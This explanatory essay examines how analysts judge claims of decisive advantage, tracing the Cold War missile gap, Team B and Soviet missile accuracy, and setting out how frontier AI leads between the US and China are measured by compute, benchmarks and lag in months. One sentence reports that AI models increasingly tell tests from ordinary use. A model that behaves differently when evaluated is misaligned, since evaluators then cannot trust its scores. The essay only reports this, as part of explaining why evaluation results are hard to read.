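# Who is ahead, and by how much: judging claims of decisive advantage in nuclear weapons and frontier AI

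## What it means to claim a decisive lead

To claim a decisive advantage is to say that one side in a rivalry is so far ahead that the other can no longer stop it from getting its way or threaten enough harm to deter it. Governments and defense analysts have made such claims about nuclear missiles both during and since the Cold War. In the 2020s, officials, AI companies and research groups began making similar claims about artificial intelligence, mostly about the United States and China. States buy weapons and restrict exports based on these claims, and some of them have been wrong. One was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, which, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, came from comparing planned American missile numbers with erroneous estimates of future Soviet ones.

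Arguments about who is ahead tend to conflate how large the lead is, how sure anyone can be of its size, and whether a lead of that size would be decisive. A country can hold a wide, well-measured lead that decides nothing, or a narrow one that matters a great deal.

### From an observation to a claim

Analysts have to infer an advantage from indirect evidence, such as a launch site in a satellite photograph, a record of a chip shipment or an AI model's score on a test. They use this evidence to estimate capability, such as the number of usable missiles or the amount of computing power. Then they model what that capability could do against an opponent and judge whether the modeled result is decisive. Each step builds on the one before it, so a mistake in an early step can affect the final judgment.

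Suppose Country A has 100 missiles in underground silos and fears that Country B could destroy them in a surprise attack. A's analysts count 60 launch sites in B, but 20 are training sites with no missile. They assume that each missile carries three warheads, when it carries two, and that each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, when the true figure is 60 percent.

By the analysts' numbers, B has 180 warheads for 100 silos, so 80 silos face two warheads and 20 face one. A silo facing one warhead has a 20 percent chance of surviving, and a silo facing two has a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2, if the warheads fail independently). About 7 silos are expected to survive (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.2). The table corrects the mistakes one at a time.

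| What the analysts have right | B's warheads | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | A's silos expected to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three figures | 180 | 80% | 7 |
| Launch sites | 120 | 80% | 17 |
| Launch sites and warheads per missile | 80 | 80% | 36 |
| All three figures | 80 | 60% | 52 |

Two of the three figures are too high by half, and the other by a third. Together, these moderate errors make a force that would keep half its missiles look like one that would keep 7.

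The final judgment can also be wrong by itself. Suppose Country A has another 50 missiles on submarines that B cannot find. Then even the mistaken figure of 7 leaves A with 57 missiles to fire back, so the lead would not be decisive whether or not anyone had miscounted the launch sites.

Analysts have particular trouble judging capability from equipment. An essay from the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2012) imagines a Russia that buys slightly better jets but gives its pilots only 20 flying hours a year and has no money left for a simulator. A count of aircraft would not show the lack of training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes a similar problem in AI, an "evaluation gap" in which test results alone do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the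 real world.

### Nuclear terms

Most of the weapons in the nuclear cases travel on ballistic missiles, which are powered only early in the flight and then coast to the target. The warhead is the part that explodes, and one missile may carry several. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land, often from a silo, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) from a submarine at sea. The United States has kept ICBMs, SLBMs and long-range bombers, which it calls its "triad", since the early 1960s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* lists 400 ICBMs, 240 SLBMs on 14 submarines, and 60 bombers. The mix matters because an attacker can learn a silo's position in advance, while a submarine on patrol is hard to find.

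A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. The University of Illinois course glossary *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions* uses the phrase more loosely, for any attack that comes before the other side's, which includes NATO's old policy of answering an overwhelming conventional invasion with nuclear weapons. A second strike is retaliation after a first strike, and the weapons still usable after a first strike are called the survivable force. Counterforce targeting is aimed at an opponent's weapons, and countervalue targeting at its cities and industry.

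Counterforce depends on accuracy. The standard measure is circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads should land. If misses follow a bell curve around the aim point, the chance of landing within a distance *r* is 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²). For a silo that only a hit within 200 meters would destroy, reducing a warhead's CEP from 200 meters to 100 raises its chance of landing close enough from 50 percent to about 94 percent. Calculations like the one for Country A, which assign warheads to targets and estimate what survives, are called exchange models. Small changes in CEP can greatly change their results.

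Mutual assured destruction (MAD) means that each of two adversaries could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The Illinois glossary defines "destroy" as killing a large fraction of the population and wrecking a large fraction of the industry. How much force that takes is a matter of judgment. Robert McNamara, US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, reportedly thought 400 deliverable "equivalent megatons" (a measure of destructive power) were enough to deter the Soviet Union. Under MAD, a state gains little from having many more warheads than its rival. A claim of decisive nuclear advantage is therefore usually a claim that MAD has stopped holding or soon will.

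### AI terms

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust during training to improve its outputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, though *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of frontier AI. It lists several rival definitions, including one based on severe risks to public safety, one based on a legal threshold for the computing used in training, and one that dismisses the term as hype. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability alone and lets the boundary move as the technology advances. Because the boundary moves, a developer can improve its models every month and still fall further behind the frontier.

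Compute is the processing power available for AI. Analysts measure it in chips, operations per second, or total operations in a training run, and the three are easy to confuse. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 100 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. At 20 percent, they perform half as many. The number of chips a country holds therefore only partly determines what it can train.

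A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. A model's score is inflated if its training data included the questions, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call data contamination. A held-out benchmark avoids this by keeping the tasks private, but outsiders then cannot inspect the tasks and have to trust whoever wrote them. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes any score harder to interpret.

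A developer can gain ability without matching its rival's compute in two ways. It can build on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of China's leading AI companies release their best models this way, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and focuses on risks from AI. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that distillation is widely believed to explain much of the recent Chinese progress, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny it.

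### Leads in stock, in performance and in time

A capability lead is the amount by which one side's measured or estimated ability exceeds the other's, and it means little without a unit. A side can lead in stock, by holding more weapons or chips, or in performance, such as a smaller CEP or a higher test score. A lead can also be measured in time, as the number of months between one side reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it.

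Even in a simple count, the size of a lead depends on which warheads are included. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated tally from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates for 2026 that the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and China has 620, a ratio of about six to one. For strategic warheads already on missiles or at bomber bases, the estimates are 1,670 and 34, or roughly 49 to one. Both ratios come from the same table, and a writer could honestly cite either.

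Commentators on AI often give both a stock, such as compute, and a time lead. The analyst Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (Hoover Institution, November 2026) that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months and that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute. 80,000 Hours gives a compute ratio more than twice as large, about 16, but a lag of about six months, at the short end of Wang's range. Whatever explains the difference between the compute figures, a given lead in chips does not correspond to a fixed lead in months.

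Scores have a similar problem. Tom's Hardware reports that the leading public American model scores 65 and the leading Chinese model 47 on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The 18-point gap does not mean the American model is 38 percent more capable, because each point may not represent the same amount of ability. Converting the gap into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. If the frontier had been gaining two points a month, the lag would be nine months; at three points a month, it would be six. Artificial Analysis had also changed its method a few weeks earlier, which pushed the Chinese models back slightly even though the models had not changed.

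A lag in months can refer to the past or to the future, though it looks like the most concrete of these measures. 80,000 Hours says the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, which is a measurement of the past. Expecting China to match today's best American model about six months from now is a forecast, and it holds only if both sides keep their present pace. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American rules on renting chips abroad and stronger defenses against distillation could stretch the lag to nine months.

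### When a lead counts as decisive

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could impose an outcome the other side could not prevent or make too costly. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a stricter definition, quoted in the LessWrong essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. His "decisive strategic advantage" is a level of advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the standard depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. It also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy, because a dominant state might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. Under either definition, whether a lead is decisive depends on what the other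 side can still do as well as on the size of the lead, and in the case of AI, what the other side can still do is disputed.

Many claims go wrong here because they model one side's options or strengths in detail but hold the other side's responses fixed or leave them out. This error is easy to make because analysts can usually list one side's weapons more confidently than they can predict the other side's behavior. The Diplomat's *Problems of Estimating Military Power Revisited* (2015) lists factors that improve an estimate of a single force, from supply bases and training to doctrine, and then objects that this approach neglects how each side's actions shape the other's in a long conflict. In the invented example, Country A might launch its missiles on warning of the attack, harden its silos, or send more submarines to sea. A country cut off from chips might rent them abroad or find ways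 to train with fewer.

Defense analysts developed net assessment partly as a remedy. It compares both sides and looks for asymmetries, including the weaknesses of the side that seems to be ahead. According to Defence Connect's *What would the Pentagon's Yoda have said about the Defence Strategic Review*, Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for four decades, complained that planners forgot the Soviet Union also had limited budgets and industry. He thought intelligence estimates overstated Soviet capabilities and missed American strengths. *Net Technical Assessment* (Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran, 2024) proposes a related method for judging who is ahead in a given military technology. Comparing both sides forces the analyst to write down what the opponent would do, but it does not make the underlying counts any better.

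### Why the evidence is contested

States hide information about their nuclear forces, and have recently been hiding more. Kristensen and colleagues call the exact number of weapons in each country "a closely held national secret". Britain announced in 2021 that it would no longer publish the size of its operational stockpile, the United States and Russia stopped exchanging public data on their deployed strategic forces in 2023, and France said in early 2026 that it too would stop giving figures. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks arsenals, warns that low transparency makes assessment harder.

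AI developers publish much more, but they choose what to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that checking companies' claims about safety and security requires "deep, secure access to non-public information", which outside analysts seldom have. Claims about capability are similarly hard to check when the model is not publicly available.

Secrecy is harder to allow for because states also reveal some capabilities on purpose. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes a trade-off: showing a secret capability can win political advantage, but it may help the adversary to counter it. For example, a navy that learned how its submarines were being tracked could change how it operates them. Green and Long find that states are more likely to signal when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, examines how China and Russia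 disclose advanced capabilities selectively so that rivals will revise their assessments. The analyst therefore works from a sample that the other side has partly chosen. A state may parade a weapon because it is impressive, and the absence of a weapon from view is weak evidence that it does not exist.

People who assess a lead often have a stake in the result. A military service that wants a new missile has a reason to find a threat that would justify it. An AI company gains customers and investors by appearing to lead, and may gain government help by appearing about to lose its lead. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarizes the review by Bengio and colleagues, lists companies' economic incentives among the obstacles to transparency. A stake does not make an estimate false, and the people with the best access to evidence often have the most to gain.

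People who agree on the size of the lead can still disagree about policy. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours starts from a similar lag, about six months, but questions whether the United States is really unable to slow down, arguing that Chinese developers keep up only with the help of American chips. Its writer says that making AI systems safe should come before building more powerful ones.

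## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

From 1957 to 1961, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs much faster than the United States. The Gaither Commission, a government-appointed panel, warned of a year of "maximum danger" around 1961, when a surprise attack might leave the United States too weak to retaliate in strength. The journalist Fred Kaplan recalled this warning in the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. In mid-1961, the Soviet Union had only four operational ICBM launchers.

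The official forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which gave the agreed judgments of the US intelligence agencies, with dissents in footnotes. The director of central intelligence, who also ran the CIA, submitted them. The estimates are now largely declassified, so readers can check each number against what the analysts knew at the time.

### How the numbers rose and fell

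The Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957, and in October the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. In December, US intelligence agencies agreed on a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could have 100 about a year after that, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

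In August 1958, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (Office of the Historian, State Department) moved the forecast for the first ten Soviet missiles to 1959, with 100 to follow in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962. The CIA (1959) attributed the delay to there having been only three more successful long-range firings and one more satellite since December 1957, fewer than analysts had expected. In November 1958, the CIA called the threat up to that point "largely psychological in nature" (CIA, 1958).

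According to footnotes in the August estimate, the analysts had picked 100 and 500 arbitrarily, to measure what Soviet industry could do, and the numbers "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". This caveat was easy to miss. In a 1968 paper filed in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), Howard Stoertz of the CIA counted the December 1957 figures, including the 500, as the greatest overestimate of the period.

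Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, claimed in February 1959 that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, reports that CIA analysts still accepted this as fact in June. The test record suggested otherwise. In November 1958, the Hyland panel, a group of missile specialists from industry and the military, expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by July 1959. When it met again in August, the count was 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet program was moving at a "deliberate" pace, but still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

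The agencies then began to count ready-to-fire launchers instead of missiles, and they disagreed much more sharply. The table gives their figures for mid-1961, which come from the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960), *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (August 1960) and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961), and from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961). For August 1960, the table uses the figures restated in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum for the CIA's deputy director for intelligence.

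| Date of estimate | CIA director or agreed range | Army and Navy | State Department | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | toward 200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | toward 200 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | 75–125 | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |

According to Parkinson and Potter, the Soviet Union actually had four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. So in August 1960 even the Army and Navy forecast more than ten times the actual number for mid-1961. For mid-1963, the CIA director forecast 400, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200, all too high, but by smaller factors. The September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125, a range that included the actual number. The Air Force dissented from that forecast too, predicting about 250.

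### Projecting from tests and factories

American analysts could track Soviet missiles in flight, but they could not see anyone building or deploying them. In a February 1961 briefing note, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote that monitoring the test range had given his staff reasonable confidence about the Soviet ICBM's range, propulsion and guidance. He called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and said he would have preferred to give no numbers. He felt he had to give them because the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not answer.

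The December 1957 estimate shows how analysts projected a force of hundreds of missiles from test launches. They had detected four launches from the new range at Tyura Tam, two of which had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence thought the other two were also satellite tests and that ICBM testing had not begun. The majority judged that the Soviets would need 20 to 50 test flights to make the missile accurate and reliable enough, at a rate that might build up to three or four a month. Twenty flights at four a month take five months, and 50 at three a month take almost 17. This range helps explain why the estimate gave a year-wide window for the first ten missiles.

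For the larger force, the analysts assumed that output would climb from six or seven missiles a month to 40 over 10 to 14 months. Getting 500 missiles to launch sites might require building more than 700, because the rest would go to training, testing and spares. If output rose steadily for 12 months, the first year would yield about 280 missiles. The other 420 would take ten or eleven months at 40 a month, so the whole program would take about two years. If output peaked at 10 a month, it would take about six years.

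No observation supported a figure of 40 over one of 10. The analysts wrote that they did not know which factories were working on the ICBM and had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce it in quantity. They reasoned that the Soviet Union had the industry, wanted the weapon and would find the resources. They also estimated that basing 500 missiles would cost $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, depending on which of four methods was used, and found that the Soviet economy could afford any of them.

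Analysts had already made this kind of mistake with aircraft. In the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, they projected 500 Soviet long-range bombers. They based this on factory floor space and on the planes they saw at a 1955 air show, where, according to the historian Tim Naftali, the Soviets had flown the same bombers past repeatedly. When CIA economists showed that the factories could not be producing so many, people who expected a Soviet buildup decided that the effort had gone into missiles, and Kaplan points out that the projected number was still 500.

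The February 1960 estimate still depended on assumptions about factories, with one plant assembling ICBMs in the low figures and two in the high. Another 1960 estimate, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* on guided missiles, reported that an exhaustive review had established no production rate and identified no operational site. Its analysts nevertheless believed that series production was under way. They based this on the time since the first tests, the success of most of them, and the faster pace of firings since early 1959.

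The projection missed a Soviet decision. American analysts concluded in 1961 that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBM, the SS-6, while developing a smaller successor. The SS-6 worked well, but it was very large, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Continued testing had convinced the analysts that the Soviets would deploy it widely. Parkinson and Potter call this a mistake based on the strongest evidence available, which seems fair, since the tests were real. But the same rocket was also launching Soviet satellites, so a test flight was weaker evidence of a coming missile force than it seemed.

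The agencies did much better with medium-range missiles. In June 1961 they expected about 250 to 300 of these to be ready very soon, and satellite photographs that summer supported the estimate. The Soviets had tested these missiles far more often than their intercontinental ones and had chosen to deploy them in bulk. Production capacity is a good guide to the size of a force only when the other side builds about as much as it can. The same assumption matters when analysts estimate a country's stock of AI chips from what its factories could make.

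### Why the agencies read the evidence differently

Stoertz maintained that the agencies shared all their evidence. But in early 1960 the Air Force briefed the intelligence board from a closely held list of suspected launch sites, and according to Parkinson and Potter, an interagency committee had to demand a written version. The larger disagreement was about how to interpret the evidence the agencies did share.

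The Air Force based its estimates on Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief held that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would build whatever force that took. He forecast 640 launchers by mid-1963 and 880 by mid-1964, and in June 1961 he forecast about 1,450 for 1966. He also believed that Soviet secrecy was extreme and American intelligence coverage poor, so he expected to see little evidence of the buildup, and failed searches did almost nothing to lower his estimate. Between February and August 1960, investigators did not find a single operational site, but the Air Force raised its estimate for mid-1961 from 185 to 200.

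In February 1960, the majority calculated that 400 to 500 Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would very probably do severe damage to the bases of the Strategic Air Command, which operated the American bombers. Because the Soviet Union would still face retaliation from bombers already in the air, some of the protected missile sites, and aircraft carriers and submarines at sea, the majority concluded that Soviet planners would not see such a force as decisive and would not pay for a crash program to build it. By August they no longer trusted the calculation to show how many missiles the Soviets wanted, because small changes in its assumptions changed the result too much. The argument over Soviet aims continued long after the missile gap, including in 1976, when outside experts reviewed the estimates.

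The Army and Navy gave more weight to the failure to find evidence of Soviet missiles. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues had overestimated the Soviet force because they had set aside the direct evidence, much of which consisted of "negative indications", as insufficient. In June 1961 the State Department argued that the estimate should include both the probable Soviet force and the largest force the Soviets could have, which it put at 200 launchers.

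The services also took positions in the estimates with their shares of the defense budget in mind, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an essay by Bird and Bird for a CIA symposium. The Air Force had the clearest interest in a high estimate because it stood to get more bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy, whose estimates were the closest to the truth, presumably preferred a low one, since they competed with the Air Force for funds and the Navy was developing its own nuclear missile, the submarine-launched Polaris.

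Kaplan argues that the CIA had no vested interest in debunking the gap and was reluctant to do so. Nearly everyone in intelligence assumed that the Soviets wanted to be able to strike first, and a force of a dozen missiles would have been too small for that. But the CIA did gain from the episode. Government directives then left military intelligence largely to the services, and Bird and Bird report that correcting the bomber and missile gaps helped the CIA win a wider role. Their account and Parkinson and Potter's both come from the CIA, so their praise of the agency calls for some caution.

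### What a failed search can show

By April 1960 an interagency group had checked about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the Tyura Tam test range, and rated none as probable, four as possible, twelve as undetermined and the rest as doubtful or negative. How much this should have lowered the estimates depends on where launch sites were likely to be.

Suppose analysts have searched half the area where launch sites could be, and would recognize any site they photographed. Suppose also that the other side has ten sites, each placed independently and equally likely to be in either half. The search would miss any one site with a probability of 0.5, and all ten with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. Finding nothing would then be strong evidence against ten sites. It would be much weaker evidence against a small force, because the search would miss a single site half the time.

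The 0.1 percent figure depends heavily on the sites being located independently of one another. If all ten are in one region, which is equally likely to be in either half, the search has a 50 percent chance of missing them all. If they are in five independently located pairs, the chance is about 3 percent. If the builder put every site in the unsearched half, perhaps because spy planes had not flown there, the search was certain to find nothing, so its result is no evidence that the sites don't exist. Poor photographs also weaken the inference. If analysts recognize only 70 percent of the sites they photograph, the chance of missing all ten independent sites rises from 0.1 to 1.3 percent.

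Soviet planners had good reasons not to place their missile sites at random, since the missiles traveled by rail and needed a great deal of support equipment, and the Soviets wanted to hide them. In the spring of 1960, American planes had not yet photographed the territory containing Plesetsk and Yur'ya, which both later proved to be ICBM complexes. The Air Force was right that the lack of missile sites in photographs of other regions did little to settle the size of the Soviet force. But it was wrong to keep its estimate high, because the same photographs were equally compatible with a very small force.

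Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, used the lack of evidence differently. From what American contractors told him about their own missile program, he estimated that a large Soviet deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Work on that scale should have left signs well beyond the launch sites, including signs that could be detected regardless of a plane's route. Parkinson and Potter write that analysts could explain away the missing launch sites but not the missing signs of a large program. Yet the official estimates changed slowly. According to Stoertz, estimators decided they could not conclude from a lack of firm evidence that the Soviets had deployed no missiles.

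### The U-2, Corona and Penkovsky

In August 1957 the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed a Soviet ICBM launch site at the Tyura Tam test range, but it could not cover most of the regions where the missiles might be. President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, because of Soviet protests and because he hoped for an arms agreement. On May 1, 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk and Yur'ya, among other targets, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

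Corona, a secret satellite program, supplied the coverage. Its first successful camera mission, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, though they were much less detailed. A mission in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time, at Plesetsk. In June and July 1961, better pictures showed complexes that analysts could recognize because they resembled the installations at the test range. By September the agencies judged they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Two of the five confirmed or possible complexes they listed were in places nobody had suspected, so there could be others, and the top of the 10-to-25 range allowed for that.

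The satellites could show that launchers were missing but not why. Analysts got part of the explanation from an accident in October 1960, when a new type of ICBM exploded at Tyura Tam, killing the head of the Soviet missile forces and many others. They slowly worked out that a successor to the SS-6 was already on the pad. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported in May 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was cultivating the impression of a huge program that barely existed. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. Parkinson and Potter judge that his word alone could not have settled the matter, but that it made a small program easier to believe. His documents also gave analysts their first full view of how the Soviet missile forces worked.

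Naftali, who has used Soviet records, says Khrushchev bluffed because he knew he was behind and feared the United States would exploit its lead. The historian John Prados adds that Khrushchev could see how well the bluff was working, because William Whalen, a US Army officer with access to the American estimates, was selling secrets to the Soviets.

### What Kennedy knew, and what the CIA admitted

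John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration over the missile gap on his way to winning the presidency in 1960. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects as a myth the common story that he did so because he had not seen the secret intelligence. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, briefed Kennedy for about two hours on July 23, 1960, and Dulles's letter to Eisenhower afterward lists Soviet missiles and bombers among the subjects. Day does not think the letter settles the question, because until satellites had covered much more of the Soviet Union, the Air Force could still argue for the worst case and Kennedy could legitimately side with it.

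The letter gives no numbers, but the official estimate on the day of the briefing was still February's, which projected 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961. If Dulles kept to it, the briefing would have supported Kennedy's charge. Day writes that CIA analysts were arguing for no more than a dozen missiles, which fits their view of the Soviet force at the time. But the danger seemed to lie a year ahead, and the CIA's forecast for then was also far too high. So Kennedy was briefed, but with wrong information. As president, he joked about his part in spreading the claim in a secretly recorded conversation with his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, calling himself one of those who had "put that myth around".

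In a paper he prepared in 1968 for the CIA's director to use with a new administration, Stoertz conceded that the estimates had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects. He argued that they "contributed" to the crisis "but they did not cause it". He attributed the crisis to the Soviet successes of 1957 and the public habit of comparing estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. The intelligence agencies had not made that comparison or published their estimates.

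This defense is reasonable for 1957, when Sputnik would have caused alarm whatever the agencies wrote, but weaker for 1960. Stoertz acknowledges in his paper that both sides in the political debate were publicly using the estimates' conclusions, and that the agencies believed the Soviet Union's best opportunity to gain an advantage would come in mid-1961. That belief was most of what people meant by the missile gap. Dulles had also defended the February 1960 figures before a Senate committee.

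Stoertz was right that the agencies did not compare the two sides, but this was part of the problem. When Kennedy asked at the July 1960 briefing how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department. Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead in deployed ICBMs by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

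## Soviet missile accuracy and the "window of vulnerability", 1976 to 1985

By the mid-1970s, satellites had largely ended the argument over how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The next claim of Soviet advantage depended on how close a Soviet warhead would land to its target, which satellites could not show. Many American officials and analysts came to believe that two new Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and the SS-19, would soon be accurate enough to destroy most of the 1,000 American Minuteman ICBMs in their underground silos.

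Both missiles carried several warheads that could each go to a different target, so one Soviet missile could threaten several American ones. An SS-19 had six warheads, and an SS-18 had eight and later ten. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, quotes a common version of the claim, that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of the American ICBM force by firing as few as 210 of their 1,400 ICBMs. At ten warheads each, 210 missiles carry 2,100 warheads, or just over two for every Minuteman silo. After such an attack, the Soviet Union would still have almost 1,200 ICBMs and the United States about 100.

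In 1978 American intelligence agencies likewise expected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of the 1,000 American silo-based missiles would survive a Soviet attack that used two warheads against each silo. The United States did not plan to field new land-based missiles that could threaten Soviet silos until the mid to late 1980s. Supporters of those missiles called the years before then a "window of vulnerability", when the Soviet Union might attack or, more plausibly, press its demands around the world.

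### Team B

US intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and then underestimated them in the 1960s. In 1964 they saw no reason to believe the Soviet Union wanted to match the American number of ICBMs, but by about 1969 it had done so. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, retired officers and public figures, began to worry that the CIA was still underrating the Soviet buildup. It proposed a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders would study the CIA's evidence and see whether they reached the same conclusions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in June 1976.

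According to Richard Pipes's *Team B* (1986), the CIA set up three outside panels. One studied Soviet air defenses, another studied missile accuracy, and the third studied what Soviet leaders wanted their nuclear forces for. "Team B" usually refers to the third panel, which Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led. He chose two Air Force generals from a list the CIA gave him and seven people who were not on it. The panel included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms control official. In the introduction to their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), the members acknowledged that the organizers had deliberately picked people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies had.

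Team B had the same raw intelligence as the CIA's own drafters and at most twelve weeks to study it. CIA officials told Pipes to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate, so he was working as an advocate. The two sides met at CIA headquarters on November 5. Howard Stoertz, who had written the agency's 1968 defense of its missile-gap estimates, led the CIA side but let junior analysts open the argument. Pipes recalls one of them sitting open-mouthed, unable to answer a question. Pipes was a participant, and his account shows who argued better at the meeting, not who was right about Soviet missiles.

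Team B mainly accused CIA analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. It argued that because Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, the analysts assumed Soviet leaders did too and read each new Soviet weapon as a deterrent. It also said they relied too heavily on "hard" data from satellites and listening posts and neglected "soft" evidence about Soviet aims, such as military writings, speeches and the history of Russian expansion. The panel concluded from the soft evidence that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It then interpreted the hard data in that light, treating civil defense shelters and hardened command posts as preparations to win a war, while the CIA had seen them as insurance or bureaucratic habit.

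It discussed accuracy only briefly, stating that the agencies had underestimated Soviet progress and referring the reader to the separate accuracy panel. It also cited the missiles' growing accuracy as one reason to think that the Soviets sought clear superiority. Ten years later, Pipes still argued that the new missiles' size and accuracy "could have no other conceivable mission" than destroying the American deterrent in wartime. The argument therefore depended on the missiles being accurate, and in 1976 nobody in Washington knew how accurate they were.

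Team B's reasoning about missing evidence was weakest on submarines. The Soviets had less hope of destroying American missile submarines than any other part of the American force, and the agencies had concluded that the Soviet Union had little chance of learning to find and track them within ten years. Team B pointed to large Soviet spending on ways of detecting submarines other than by sound. Given that effort, it wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand." It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such a system without the Americans noticing.

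The lack of a visible system should have made Team B think a working one was less likely. Team B had some excuse, because detection equipment aboard a ship or plane is easier to hide than an ICBM complex, and the Navy was withholding much of the evidence. Team B also asked for a neutral scientific review and claimed only that the probability of Soviet success was "not zero", though that is true of almost any probability. Like the Air Force during the missile gap, Team B was so sure of what the Soviets wanted that it hardly treated the failure to find a system as evidence against its view.

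### The case for and against the exercise

Pipes's best argument is that nobody can interpret a weapon without some idea of its purpose. A knife in a chef's hands means something different from the same knife in a gang leader's. Analysts who refuse to discuss intentions will still assume some, probably their own. Pipes also cites an official of the advisory board who said that a CIA review of its own estimates on air defense, accuracy and objectives had found ten years of poor performance. When Pipes joined the National Security Council staff in 1981, he judged the estimates written since 1976 to be far better. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the report on similar grounds and maintains that some of the faults the report identified persist in American assessments.

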